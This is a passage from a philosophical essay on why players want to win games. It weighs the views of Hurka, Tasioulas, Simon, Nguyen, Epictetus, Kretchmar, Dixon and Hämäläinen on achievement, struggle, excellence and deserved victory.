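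Luck raises another difficulty. Hurka defines achievement as realizing a goal with a justified belief that one would do so. At the start of an even match, neither player has good grounds to believe that she will win, so it is doubtful whether the winner's last 7 units should count. A champion playing a beginner has excellent grounds, but beating a beginner isn't hard. Hurka could perhaps require only that the belief become justified during play, as the winner's plan begins to work. Even so, chance affects the result most in the closest matches, which many players like best.

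### Whether play comes first

John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of Hurka and Tasioulas, contends that play, not achievement, is the primary good in games. *Games and the Good Life* (Ridge 2021) gives a full account of Tasioulas's reply. He points out that striving explains little of the appeal of many games. Pensioners at a weekly bingo game enjoy leaving things to fate, and factory workers kicking a ball about at lunch are not trying to accomplish much. He suspects that defending games as achievements extends the work ethic into people's free time.

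Tasioulas allows that games can contain valuable achievements, but he claims that overcoming a difficulty has value only within an activity that is already worthwhile for some other reason. He calls this other reason a framing value, and in games it is typically play. To show that difficulty is not enough, he describes Joe, who spends his life counting the blades of grass in as many lawns as he can and remembering the totals. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day and fasts every other day. He accepts these restrictions for the sake of the activity, which gives him a sense of fulfilment but not much pleasure. He becomes ten times as good at it as an amateur would be, but Tasioulas thinks this skill is worth practically nothing.

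Hurka can answer this, because he allows that a hierarchy of repetitive tasks may have little value, and few tasks are more repetitive than Joe's. Tasioulas's second version of the case is harder to answer. In it, Joe counts grass for fun on no more than seven days a year, other people take it up and compete with him, and they hold an annual festival. His skill now looks more like a real achievement, although the counting is just as repetitive. Hurka could say that the festival adds pleasure and company, which are good in themselves, without changing the value of the counting. Ridge mentions another possible defence, that people seem to admire the holders of pointless world records, such as a man who grew more than nine metres of fingernails, for their perseverance.

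Ridge agrees with Tasioulas that a framing value is needed but thinks that it need not be play. It could be the beauty of a chess combination, or even the exercise that a bored professional footballer gets. He also doubts that many enthusiasts would say they play to have achievements. They might well say that they want an engaging challenge. The difference matters to players who fail, because they have still had the challenge but not the achievement.

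If Tasioulas is right, the result of a game matters less than it does in Hurka's calculations, because both sides get the good of playing and the winner gets only a little more. A fierce wish to win might reduce the good of playing. Gingerich (2018), in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, argues that games are valuable partly because they give players an experience of freedom. A draughts player who can't work out the best move may find it liberating to choose among several promising ones, or may feel frustrated. Gingerich suggests that her reaction may depend on whether she is fooling around or desperately trying to win.

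But play does not explain very well why people practise. Hurka makes a related argument in *How Much Are Games Like Art?* that if all that mattered were working at the limit of one's abilities, a novice climber would have no reason to improve, since an easy climb can stretch her as fully as a hard one stretches an expert. The same goes for fun, since beginners often have plenty of it. Tasioulas's emphasis on play probably describes lunch-break football better than Hurka's emphasis on achievement, which is probably the better description of someone who has spent ten years on her backhand. C. Thi Nguyen replies to Hurka in *Defending Games* that achievement alone cannot explain the variety of ways in which people play. That seems right, but achievement remains a large part of what serious competitors want.

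### Opponents as partners

Simon describes competitive sport as "a mutually acceptable quest for excellence through challenge", a phrase Torres and Hager (2007) quote in *De-emphasizing Competition in Organized Youth Sport*. Opponents agree to set each other the best test they can, and each tries to pass the other's test. Simon calls winning "an important criterion, sometimes the criterion" of having met the challenge. On his view, winning is how players tell that they have done well, but it is not the purpose of playing.

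Victory can be an inaccurate measure of excellence. Human Kinetics' *Competition and fair play* describes contests that the philosopher Nicholas Dixon regards as failed because a referee's mistake or a player's cheating decides the result, so winning does not show that the winners were the better side. Someone who wanted victory only as a measure of excellence should get no satisfaction from such a win.

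Simon's view also helps explain some decisions that the rules do not settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just scored when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules forbade only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack was no longer a base runner, but the umpire called the teammate out. The philosopher John Russell defends the call on the grounds that baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, and would have turned into wrestling if the play had stood. His argument is a good reason to think that excellence is part of the purpose of baseball, but it doesn't show that excellence is what each player wants, and Mack evidently wanted the run.

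Torres and Hager apply the theory to youth leagues that want to make sport less competitive. The standards of the American National Alliance for Youth Sports, for example, rule out scores and league tables for children under nine. Torres and Hager object that scores show how the sides' skills compare, so a league that stops keeping score loses useful information, even if winning isn't the purpose of the game.

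If the score matters only as evidence of excellence, there is reason to keep it only as long as nobody has a better measure. Suppose that an infallible coach told both players after every match exactly how well each had played. A player who cared about the score only as evidence would have no more use for it. Many players surely would still rather have won, so they must want something besides excellence and the knowledge of it. Informed reflection has much the same effect as the coach, because it gives a player full knowledge of how well she played. Railton's adviser could still want an ordinary player, who has no such coach, to care about the score, since it may be the best evidence she can get.

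Philosophers who follow Simon often borrow the distinction between external and internal goods from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). MacIntyre imagines paying a bright seven-year-old in sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for a win. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will in time come to want what chess itself offers, such as analytical skill, strategic imagination and the intensity of competition, and if he cheats then, he defeats himself. The sweets are an external good because he could get them in other ways and his having them leaves fewer for other people. The skills are internal to the practice, and one player's excellence in them can benefit everyone who takes part, as when someone finds a new idea in an opening.

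According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Simon's followers class the goods most directly connected to victory as external and those connected to excellence as internal. This works well for money and fame, and so for the wish for esteem, but less well for victory itself, because the only way to win a game of chess is to play chess. MacIntyre even counts the intensity of competition among the goods of the game, and competition would not be very intense if neither player minded losing.

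John Rawls, in section 79 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), separates four kinds of ends in a game. The rules set an aim, such as scoring the most runs. Players have their own motives, such as excitement or exercise, and the game may serve social purposes that none of them know about. Opponents also share the end of a good play of the game. They can achieve it only if they play fairly, the sides are roughly even and everyone feels that they are playing well. When this happens, they all take pleasure in the same thing. Rawls uses the example to explain how citizens of a just society could share an end, but it is a plausible account of games too. It is also less demanding than Simon's, because two mediocre pub teams can have a good game without much excellence on either side.

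### The training objection

Nguyen, in *Competition as Cooperation*, argues that Simon's theory doesn't fit how people play once a game has started. Suppose a basketball player can take either an easy shot for two points or a difficult lay-up. If she values excellence and sees winning only as a measure of it, she should attempt the lay-up, because she will display more skill if it goes in and probably learn more even if it doesn't. But in a real game she takes the easy shot. Nguyen adds that two players who were both truly seeking excellence together would take turns setting each other problems that were hard but just within reach, which is what people call training.

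Nguyen directs the objection at Simon, but it is also a problem for Hurka's units. Suppose, with invented odds, that a simple plan has the seven-goal structure and a 90 per cent chance of winning, and that a more elaborate plan has nine goals, as in the second row of the table, and a 30 per cent chance. If the player achieves the lesser goals either way, the simple plan is worth 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 16.3 on average and the elaborate one 14 + 0.3 × 9 = 16.7. The elaborate plan scores slightly higher, although it is only a third as likely to win. Hurka would presumably not recommend it, since he says that success in a game usually means reaching the goal as efficiently as the rules allow, but the units alone don't explain why a player should care about efficiency.

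Nguyen suggests a repair to Simon's view. Players may seek *competitive* excellence, which is skill at winning by permitted means, rather than athletic excellence in general. Taking the easy shot is then the excellent choice. This handles the example but somewhat weakens the idea that victory is only a measure. A player can't work out what would be competitively excellent without asking what would help her win, so she has to aim at winning in order to be excellent. Winning still need not be valuable in itself. An archer has to aim at the target to show her skill, but she needn't think that hitting it matters for its own sake.

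Nguyen thinks a deeper problem remains. If a match is cooperative only because it is a mutual quest, each player should intend to help the other become excellent, but a player blocking a shot does not intend this. This objection seems decisive against the idea that players cooperate in every move. It is weaker against a version of Simon's theory that uses Rawls's distinction. Players might want a good contest when they choose an opponent and agree on the rules, and then simply try to win. Similarly, opposing barristers can both care about justice and still spend the trial arguing for their own clients. Simon says that competitors cooperate to create the best possible challenge for each other, and an opponent trying to win usually provides a better challenge than one trying to help. With this change, however, Simon's theory comes close to Nguyen's, in which players adopt the wish to win for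 the sake of the struggle. The main remaining disagreement is whether players want excellence or the struggle itself.

Nguyen gives a good example in which he and his wife are equally good at racquetball and enjoy their close games. A professional offers him free lessons, and he declines because he would soon be too good for their games to stay close. He gives up a chance at excellence but doesn't seem to be making a mistake. A defender of Simon could say that he is putting his marriage ahead of the purpose of the sport. Nguyen asks why the Olympics, rather than games between friends or couples, should settle what that purpose is. It is hard to find a reason in the rules of racquetball, so excellence is probably one of the things people reasonably want from sport rather than the purpose of all of it.

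Even players who do want competitive excellence may need to care about winning more than the theory allows. Hurka observes that handling pressure is one of the main challenges in many games. A five-foot putt is harder when it will decide the Open Championship than it is on the practice green. He thinks most people can't feel serious pressure unless they have something at stake beyond a temporary interest in the result, which is why many amateurs play for money. He quotes the golfer Lee Trevino's remark that pressure is playing for five dollars with only two in your pocket. Someone who regarded victory purely as a measurement would find the putt easier, so holing it would be less of an achievement by Hurka's own standard.

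## The view that players want the struggle and adopt the wish to win for its sake

A golfer who wants the challenge of a putt under pressure has to care about the result while she stands over the ball, but that doesn't mean she has to care the next morning. C. Thi Nguyen thinks people can want to win in this temporary way. They want the struggle and can't have it without trying to win, so they get themselves to want to win until the game is over. He calls this striving play. In achievement play, by contrast, a person plays because she values winning itself or something it brings, such as money or honour.

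One person can do both. In *Games and the art of agency*, Nguyen says he might play poker both for the money and for the joy of the struggle. Striving play doesn't have to be for its own sake. Someone who runs marathons for her health is a striving player, because the running does her good wherever she finishes.

### A wish adopted for the game

In ordinary life people choose means for the sake of ends. A commuter runs to catch a bus and would be glad if it waited. A runner in a race does the reverse and makes the finish line her goal so that she will have to run. Suits had described this reversal for prelusory goals, such as getting a ball through a hoop, but his definition allows a player to take up both the goal and the struggle in order to win. Nguyen extends the reversal to winning, which the player also takes up for the sake of the activity.

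Nguyen's example is an evening with a new board game. The players learn from the rule book that whoever collects the most green cardboard tokens wins. Nobody wanted green tokens before, but within an hour the players care intensely about who has more of them. When the evening is over, somebody puts all the tokens away in a plastic bag. Nguyen calls a goal like this a disposable end. An achievement player also stops caring about green tokens but carries her wish to win into the next game, whereas a striving player sets that wish aside too.

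During a game, winning has to feel as if it matters in itself. Nguyen tells of a friend's ten-year-old son who enjoyed a game of Monopoly so much that whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him money in order to bankrupt him again. Similarly, if a chess player without a clock kept in mind that she was playing for the struggle, she would have a reason to put off checkmate. She would have to worry about winning too soon as well as about losing, and could never be fully absorbed in the game.

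Nguyen argues that such a player really wants to win and isn't just pretending, as a con man pretends to love a millionaire. The con man chooses his actions to get the money and will harm his victim if that helps, whereas the striving player chooses hers during the game to win, and she feels real success and failure. Her wish is also not much like the fear of someone watching a monster film, who shrieks but stays in his seat, because a chess player who fears for her queen moves it.

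The best evidence that people can adopt the wish to win for the sake of the struggle comes from what Nguyen calls stupid games, which are fun only if you try to win and most fun when you fail. In Twister, players try hard to keep their balance, and the best moment is when they all collapse in a heap. They have to try to win for the game to make sense, even though winning is a poor reason to play it.

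His refusal of the free racquetball lessons, which would have ended his close games with his wife, is less conclusive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a close game is worth 5 to him and a lopsided one 1, and that a win adds *w* and a loss subtracts *w*. Suppose also that lessons would raise his chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent. Without lessons, a game is worth 5 on average, because wins and losses cancel out. With lessons, it is worth 1 + 0.9*w* − 0.1*w* = 1 + 0.8*w*, which is more than 5 only if *w* is more than 5. He could therefore care a good deal about winning, and go on caring afterwards, and still be right to refuse. His refusal shows only that he values close games more than extra wins.

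### What reflection would endorse

If players are striving in Nguyen's sense, informed reflection endorses wanting to win during a game, but not victory as a lasting end. A player who thinks carefully about why she plays tennis on Saturdays will realize that she has good reason to want victory until the last point, even though it isn't one of the things she wants from life. Brandt's therapy of dwelling on the facts might well remove the wish to win, and would certainly spoil the match if she tried it while playing. Railton's adviser could approve of her having the wish during the match and giving it up afterwards.

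The wish to win works only while the player forgets what it is for, which may seem suspicious. Nguyen answers by distinguishing two kinds of aim that people cannot pursue directly. Someone who loves another person for the sake of his own pleasure doesn't really love her, even if he keeps the motive out of mind. People also can't relax by concentrating on relaxing, but nothing goes wrong if they take up some other goal in order to relax. Nguyen thinks games are like relaxing. The player makes a move in order to win, tries to win in order to have the struggle, and wants the struggle because she enjoys it. She ignores the later reasons during play, but they are still her reasons, and remembering them afterwards won't make her feel fooled. She is in a much better position than Carlsmith's Alfred, who would stop caring about his robot puppy if he learned the truth.

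The player does not entirely lose touch with her other concerns. Nguyen describes her as having a temporary self, with its own goals and abilities, inside her ordinary one. Her ordinary self still checks now and then whether everyone is having a good time, and she will stop playing if a fire alarm goes off or a friend in trouble messages her. If charades makes the guests bicker, they can stop playing, and their wish to win fades.

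This argument supports the wish to win a particular contest more than the wish to rank higher, and it hardly supports the wish for esteem. Nguyen allows that a disposable end can last a long time. Scott Kretchmar doubts that sport could have its drama of loss and redemption unless winning really mattered. In reply, Nguyen imagines playing in an amateur football league and caring about winning for many seasons because he enjoys the ups and downs. The end is still disposable, he says, as long as he took it up for that experience and has not tied it to his other lasting interests. This makes the theory more flexible but harder to test. A woman who has wanted the league title for ten years would behave much the same whether or not she was striving, and the difference might show only when she retired.

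### How an opponent's hostility can do some good

Nguyen says that, more than once, someone has brought a belligerent guest to his house who ruined all conversation. When Nguyen got out a board game, the guest tried to destroy the other players, and they began to enjoy the evening because his attacks were now the kind of obstacles they wanted. He had no wish to please them, but the game and their desire for a struggle together turned his hostility into a benefit.

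Nguyen offers this as an alternative to theories that explain the benefit by what the players intend or agree to. Simon's mutual quest for excellence is one such theory. Another comes from the philosopher Steven Weimer, who explains the benefit mainly by consent. On his view, if we have agreed to play basketball, I fulfil my side of the agreement by blocking your shot. Nguyen objects that people can consent to a game and get nothing worth having from it. In one of his cases, an expert martial artist seeks out cocky beginners, gets their consent and humiliates them. In another, a man angry with his wife suggests the board game Diplomacy, in which players lie to and swindle their friends, because he expects her to hate it. She agrees to play and is miserable all night.

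They lack a game that suits them or an opponent near their own level. Nguyen therefore divides the responsibility among the design of the rules, the match between the players and the setting that brings them together. Once these are right, players can stop looking after each other and simply try to win. Some games could never work, such as a contest in which two people insult each other until one cries. In what he calls a cheap shot, Nguyen also mentions that James Naismith said he invented basketball to stop a group of bored children from roughhousing during a blizzard.

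Nguyen and Zagal (2016), in *Good Violence, Bad Violence*, apply the idea to online games and find more exceptions. In a shooting game, a player can wait where defeated opponents re-enter the game and kill them before they can react. The rules usually permit this, but it is miserable for the victims. The paper also describes an uncle who enjoys crushing beginners at chess and a nephew who longs to outplay him and is too inexperienced to see that he has no chance. Both consent and play for the experience, but the nephew is only humiliated. Nguyen and Zagal conclude that very few games are designed well enough that players can use every legal tactic and trust the game to make it enjoyable for their opponents.

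So kind intentions matter somewhat more than the story of the houseguest suggests. Someone had to choose the game, and in the uncle's case a little kindness would have been enough. Designers can supply some of the help that players don't. Matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill, and most *Mario Kart* games give better equipment to drivers at the back than to those in front. In Nguyen and Zagal's ideal game, a player's best move would also give the opponent the best challenge.

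Nguyen's claim that the contest becomes zero-sum when the players permanently care about winning is too strong if "zero-sum" is meant strictly. In the earlier example of a close match, the play was worth 5 to each side and the result added or subtracted 3, so even the loser gained by playing. If both are striving players, and we ignore a disappointment that fades on the way home, each is left with 5. Suppose instead that a houseguest gets nothing from the play itself, so that he has 3 if he wins and −3 if he loses, while his host has 5 either way. The evening is then worth 8 in total if the guest wins and 2 if he loses. A generous host should therefore be pleased afterwards to have lost, though trying to lose would have spoiled the game for him.

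### Whether the struggle is enough

Nguyen uses imaginary twins to separate the struggle from the skill it produces. Thi values being highly skilled, while Iht values the experience of learning and of fighting a difficult opponent. A scientist offers them a safe memory-deleter, taken monthly, that erases any badminton skill they have gained since the last dose. Thi refuses at once, but Iht should accept eagerly, because he can repeatedly enjoy the exciting early part of learning. Later, when both twins are at the top of their sports, they hear of a secret training programme that would bring them a lifetime of easy wins. Thi should take it, but Iht may reasonably turn it down.

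Nguyen uses the twins to argue that we can't learn what a sport is for from its rules, since they give points for skill whichever twin is playing. The two offers are also a good test of one's own reasons for playing. I suspect many keen players would side with Iht about the easy wins and with Thi about the deleter.

Players would not want to win without a struggle, but they would also hate to learn that a year's practice had left them where they began. If so, they want both the struggle and the skill. The deleter would also keep the games in Suits's utopia from going stale, and its lack of appeal suggests that people there would want more than an endless supply of fresh struggles.

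Hurka would side with Thi, because he thinks difficult achievement explains more of the value of games than the experience of striving does. Nguyen often describes that experience as aesthetic. A climber can enjoy the elegance of her movements and the harmony between her abilities and a task she can only just manage. Hurka agrees that such experiences have value but doubts that they have enough. A distance runner who pushes through exhaustion does something hard and admirable but not especially beautiful. He suggests that a beautiful move may be beautiful because it is difficult, since beauty and difficulty can both come from fitting many different parts together precisely. Players also do not always have attention to spare. When the basketball player Kawhi Leonard took a last-second shot to win a play-off series, he had to think about the rim and the defender's hand, and admiring his own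 harmony with the task could have made him miss.

Finally, Hurka argues that a person who got all the sensations of a hard climb from Nozick's experience machine would be much worse off than a real climber. This is a serious problem for anyone who values only the experience. But Nguyen's original definition of striving play also covers people who value engaging in the activity, and a person in the machine isn't climbing anything. A player who values the activity could refuse the machine and still not care whether she reached the top.

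Hurka notes that rules make games harder and infers that difficulty is the point of games. Nguyen replies that designers may add difficulty for the experience it produces. If so, an easier game can sometimes be better, for instance because it gives players a feeling of power and ease. This seems right about many games that people play to unwind, but less convincing about games they practise for years.

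Hurka and Nguyen also disagree about whether a player has reason to be glad of a win once the game is over. For Hurka, the winner has a modest but lasting reason to be glad, because she has achieved something the loser has not. A pure striving player has no such reason. Most people who win a hard match are probably still a little pleased the next day, and it isn't obvious that reflection should change that. Hurka's point about pressure is also awkward for Nguyen, because players who care about winning only while they play may miss the struggle of coping with pressure, which they might have wanted.

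### When the wish outlasts the game

Another worry is that people who take up the wish to win may be unable to give it up afterwards. Nguyen's later work gives reason to take this seriously. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not yet reached the step goals on their fitness trackers. He calls this value capture. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings offer a simplified version of them, typically a number, and she lets it take over her decisions, perhaps willingly, without adapting it to her own life.

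People can use a number as a stand-in for something richer without capture, as long as they sometimes step back and ask whether it is helping. But many people have told Nguyen that they started wearing a tracker for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that larger goal. A striving player does something similar when she takes up an artificial goal for a larger purpose, puts the purpose out of mind and relies on herself to remember it later. If she stops checking whether the game is still worth playing, she may come to want the score permanently.

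Nguyen came close to this in his own sport, climbing. Climbers grade routes by difficulty, and like most beginners he tried to work his way up the scale. He was miserable and began to dread climbing days. Eventually he started looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and he enjoyed the sport again. His latest book, *The Score* (January 2026), tells a similar story about his career. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, he had come to assume that success in philosophy meant publishing in highly ranked places, and he was so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession.

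According to a Publishers Weekly review, Nguyen's book *The Score* argues that keeping score makes play more creative and absorbing, but that institutions that keep score end up with rigid policies and distorted values. His 2024 paper explains that this happens because administrators who have never met need figures that mean the same everywhere, so they leave out whatever depends on local knowledge. The best evidence that such figures change what people want comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Applicants had often asked themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, but after a magazine began ranking the schools, most seemed to care directly about the rankings.

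Organized sport falls on both sides of this contrast. Nguyen's account of how competition benefits both players depends on good opponents, and he says that formal settings need good ranking and matching systems to provide them. A chess rating serves this purpose well, but it is also a public, standardized number that follows a player from game to game, which is the sort of thing he warns about. Unlike a game of charades, a rated game changes a number that both players will still see the next day. The systems that make a good struggle possible may therefore also turn a temporary wish to win into a lasting wish to rank higher.

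How often this happens in sport is an empirical question, and Nguyen's evidence from games comes mostly from his own life. Even if it happened often, reflection could still favour the temporary wish. A captured player who looked back on how she came to care about her rating would see that she began caring about it for the sake of something else, and might well stop. But Railton's adviser would have to allow for the risk in advance. If someone had never been able to stop dwelling on a defeat after leaving the club, the adviser might recommend unrated games or a sport with no opponents.

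### Epictetus on playing ball

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus thought that a player should not start caring about the outcome in the first place. In *How magnanimity is consistent with care*, a chapter of his *Discourses*, he asks how a person can be careful in what he does and yet stay calm about how it turns out. He points to dice players, who cannot control the throw but can use it skilfully, and to good ball players, who care about throwing and catching the ball well but don't think the ball itself is good or bad. In the translation in the Perseus online library, we should be "careful as to the play, but indifferent as to the ball". His model is Socrates, who joked with his accusers at his trial, which Epictetus compares to playing skilfully with his own life as the ball.

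Epictetus's ideal player is evidently indifferent to the result as well as to the ball, since Epictetus admires Socrates even though Socrates lost his case. Indifference to the ball alone would not set this player apart, because on Suits's account no golfer needs to value a ball's being in a hole. Nguyen's striving player is also indifferent to the result before and after the game, but not during it. She plays partly for the sweating and the surge of adrenaline over the green tokens, whereas Epictetus asks what kind of play it can be if people throw and catch in fear. His player has no wish to win that must be given up afterwards, and there is little risk that the game's goal will take over the player's values. Epictetus admits that combining care with indifference is difficult but insists that it is possible.

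Epictetus also differs from Nguyen about the purpose of play, and is closer to the philosophers who value excellence than to those who value the struggle. He says that a weaver does not make the wool but shows his art on whatever wool he receives, and that the ball is likewise material for the player. He adds that when a man leaves court unharmed, everyone he meets will congratulate him on his escape, but a person who understands such matters will first want to know how he behaved.

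## The view that winning itself is worth wanting

Few athletes are nearly as indifferent to results as Epictetus. A woman who won her club's tennis final twenty years ago may still enjoy thinking about it, and Nguyen's account of striving play doesn't easily explain why. Scott Kretchmar thinks theories like Nguyen's and Simon's leave out something important about her. He holds that victory is more than a sign of skill or an excuse for a struggle, that players want to have it and keep it, and that some of the best things in sport depend on this desire.

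### Tests and contests

Kretchmar's case builds on a distinction he drew in 1975 between tests and contests. Torres and López Frías (2024), in *A trajetória filosófica de Scott Kretchmar*, illustrate it with a 1,500-metre run. Someone who runs to find out whether she can finish within a set time is taking a test. She can do this alone, and she either passes or fails. If she runs against an opponent to find out which of them is faster, she is in a contest, and the two runners differ by degree. A test becomes a contest when several people take it together and commit to outdoing each other.

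The results of a test and a contest can easily differ. Suppose Anna runs the distance in 4 minutes 50 seconds and Beth in 4 minutes 58. If the target was five minutes, both have passed the test, but Beth has lost the contest. If it was 4 minutes 45, both have failed the test, but Anna has won the contest. A runner who only wanted to pass tests would need a stopwatch but no opponent. A contest gives her the further goal of beating someone who is trying just as hard to beat her.

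This doesn't yet show that she should want it. As Torres and López Frías note, Kretchmar's early view of competition has much in common with the one Simon developed later. But in 1986 Kretchmar rejected the idea, which he found in Warren Fraleigh's work, that knowledge of the competitors' relative ability is the only value inherent in sport. He thought facing a challenge and not knowing how it will end are valuable too. If he is right, a contest is more than a way of measuring people, and an infallible coach who told two runners exactly how good they were would not give them everything they wanted from a race.

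### Possessing a victory

Kretchmar defended the wish to win more directly in *Competition, Redemption, and Hope* (2012), which criticizes Simon's theory of the mutual quest. According to Nguyen, the paper starts from the idea that competitors want to *have won*, not just to strive, and that having won matters to them afterwards.

Wishes of this form are common. People are glad long afterwards to have written a novel or crossed a desert on foot, and nobody thinks they are confused. On Hurka's account, a winner already has some lasting reason to be glad, because she reached a difficult goal. Kretchmar's athlete wants something more specific, since she partly treasures having beaten an opponent. It isn't obvious that more information would remove this wish, because she knew even while playing that nothing depends on where a tennis ball lands.

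Nguyen grants that many people play to win for its own sake, and that their wish to win is not a disposable end. He denies that they play in a better way than people who play for the struggle, or that sports exist for winners rather than strivers. He allows that some sporting institutions may exist for winners. Elite sporting institutions select the most skilful people for a given game, whereas friends and families choose a game that suits them.

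This is a good reply to anyone who claims that all players ought to care about victory permanently, but it does not answer the more modest claim that a player who does care about it is making no mistake. To answer that claim, Nguyen would have to rely on his moral argument for striving play. He says that if both opponents really want to win, each is blocking one of the other's genuine goals in life, so their competition can never fully turn into cooperation.

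One person's win frustrates another's wish to win, but how much this harms the loser varies a great deal. Two rivals who meet forty times in ten years can each have victories to remember, whereas most people who reach an Olympic final do so once. People also accept this kind of harm outside sport. When two candidates want the same job, only one can get it, yet few of us would tell either to stop wanting it. The wish to have won therefore seems defensible when the loser can bear the loss or will get another chance, though it is less generous than the wish for a good struggle.

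### What losers say

Kretchmar also complains that cooperative theories of sport sound like rationalizations that losers come up with after the event. The complaint has some truth in it, because people often start to stress the importance of taking part only once they have lost.

The argument is weak, because a theory can be true even if losers have a motive for believing it. Nguyen does not answer it separately, but his refusal of the racquetball lessons counts against it, since he gives up future wins before he has any defeat to explain away. Winners sometimes praise a great match as warmly as losers do, and studies of how medallists feel are better evidence than what either side says after a match.

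Paul Gaffney makes a more careful version of the complaint in his essay *Moral Victories*, which Human Kinetics summarizes. He thinks a loser who plays especially well can achieve something real and deeply satisfying. But he holds that the satisfaction depends partly on the prospect of real victories later, and that a team can have only so many moral victories before they become dispiriting.

If players wanted only the struggle, a tenth narrow defeat should be worth about as much to them as the first. Gaffney is surely right that it usually isn't. Nguyen could reply that a story gets boring when it ends the same way ten times, and Simon that a team which keeps losing has reason to think it isn't improving. Both explanations are plausible for some teams, but neither explains very well why a team that has visibly improved and plays thrilling matches is still sick of losing them.

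### Redemption

Kretchmar's most interesting argument is that a loser can redeem himself the next time only if winning was important in the first place. He thinks cooperative theories can't explain this part of the drama of sport. He has also lectured on redemption, and according to Hamilton College's *Sport is about human redemption, Kretchmar tells audience*, he told listeners at an American college that losers as well as winners can come away with some contentment. So he doesn't think victory is the only thing that makes sport worthwhile.

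Roughly, the argument is that a player can redeem a defeat only if she still regards it as a loss when the next chance comes. If her wish to win ended with the match, she would have nothing to put right in the next one. She might enjoy the next match just as much, but winning it would not redeem the earlier defeat.

Nguyen's answer is that a disposable end can last for several seasons, so winning need not be one of her ultimate ends. But this concedes much of Kretchmar's view, because the wish must now outlast the match and the defeat must go on hurting for months. They still disagree about whether she wants to win for the sake of the drama or finds the season dramatic because she wants to win.

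An imaginary choice helps to separate wanting to win for its own sake from wanting to win for the sake of the drama. A player has lost a final on the last point. She can have another season that is just as gripping and ends the same way, or a duller one in which she wins the title. If she adopted the wish to win for the drama, she has good reason to choose the gripping season. Many players would probably choose the title. They might regret the dull season, but they would think that choosing the gripping one missed the point of coming back.

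Not everyone gets this redemption, however. In a league of twenty equally good teams with one title a season, a player who stays for twenty seasons has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of winning the title at least once. More than a third of such players would retire without it, despite being as good as the rest. Kretchmar's argument is therefore more reassuring for people who want to win matches, since nearly everyone wins some, than for people who most want to win the championship.

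The player also wouldn't be satisfied with just any win. If her opponent in the next final withdrew with food poisoning, she would have the title, but it would hardly make up for the year before.

### What an undeserved winner has won

Dixon (1999), in *On Winning and Athletic Superiority*, examines several kinds of win that seem to lack something. His central idea is that a contest should show which side is better, and that the better side is the one that displays more athletic skill, including strategy, poise and toughness. Hämäläinen (2013), in *Three Standards of Athletic Superiority*, discusses Dixon's examples in detail.

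Dixon describes several contests whose winners, he thinks, did not deserve to win. In one football match, the referee wrongly disallows three goals by the stronger visiting side, then gives the home side a penalty it should not have had, and the home side wins. In another, the stronger side hits the posts repeatedly, has its other shots stopped by wind, mud and a badly placed referee, and loses to a freak deflection. His cases of cheating are the goal Diego Maradona scored with his hand at the 1986 World Cup and Ben Johnson's drug-assisted sprint at the 1988 Olympics. In a further case, a defender deliberately fouls an attacker to prevent a near-certain goal, the goalkeeper saves the penalty, and the defender's team goes on to win.

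Hämäläinen replies that one side can do better than its opponent in three ways: by showing more skill, by doing better at reaching the game's goal by permitted means, or by having the better official result. Hämäläinen holds that a contest fails to some degree whenever these standards conflict. The table applies them to the matches above and to one Hämäläinen adds, in which a dominant but unlucky side wins 3–1 through three wrongly awarded penalties.

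| What affected the match | More skill | Better by permitted means | Official winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refereeing errors or cheating | Side B | Side B | Side A |
| A deliberate foul or bad luck | Side B | Side A | Side A |
| Bad luck, cancelled out by refereeing errors | Side A | Side B | Side A |

The official winner gets something different in each of the three rows. If side A cheated, then on Suits's account it has not won, and has only the official result and whatever comes with it. If it was lucky, it has won but has less to be proud of. In the last row the more skilful side won, as it should have, but in the wrong way. Hämäläinen thinks this makes the victory somewhat disappointing, though he admits the failure is mild. Many players would probably say that the mistakes had merely evened things out.

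MacRae, in *A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports* (2023), distinguishes securing a victory from earning one. Rosie Ruiz joined the 1980 Boston Marathon less than a mile from the end, crossed the line ahead of the real runners and kept the title for about a week. The sprinter Pauline Davis-Thompson, by contrast, finished behind Marion Jones in the 200 metres at the Sydney Olympics and received the gold medal only years later, after officials had stripped Jones of it for doping. Hämäläinen stresses that Davis-Thompson never felt the victory in front of the crowd. Yet her medal, which she had earned, is clearly worth more than the week of esteem Ruiz got for a race she hadn't won.

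Someone who learns that her own victory was like Ruiz's, perhaps because a coach bribed the referee without telling her, would normally stop enjoying it. So she wanted a deserved victory, and full knowledge removes her belief that she had one, but not the wish. Not everybody reacts this way. Maradona knew what he had done and joked that the hand of God had scored. Human Kinetics also summarizes an essay by Steffen Borge, who defends Maradona on the grounds that players in elite sport leave it to the referee to enforce the rules. Even if that excuses Maradona, it doesn't show that the goal was a good one to have scored.

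### Whether deserving to win is enough

Players who want only deserved victories seem to want both to deserve the win and to get it, since a hollow victory and an undeserved defeat each leave them without something they wanted. If they wanted only to deserve it, victory would matter just as a measure of skill, and the side with three disallowed goals would be satisfied. Its players showed more skill, and everyone who watched the replay knows it, yet they are furious. Some of their anger may be about points and prize money, but people also argue over line calls in casual games in the park.

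Dixon's most revealing example supports the same conclusion. In it, an unseeded player beats Steffi Graf in a Wimbledon final during the years when Graf dominated women's tennis. Nobody cheats, and there are no bad calls or strokes of luck. Graf has an off day. Dixon says the unseeded player deserves her victory, although Graf is still the better player and would probably win nine of ten matches between them.

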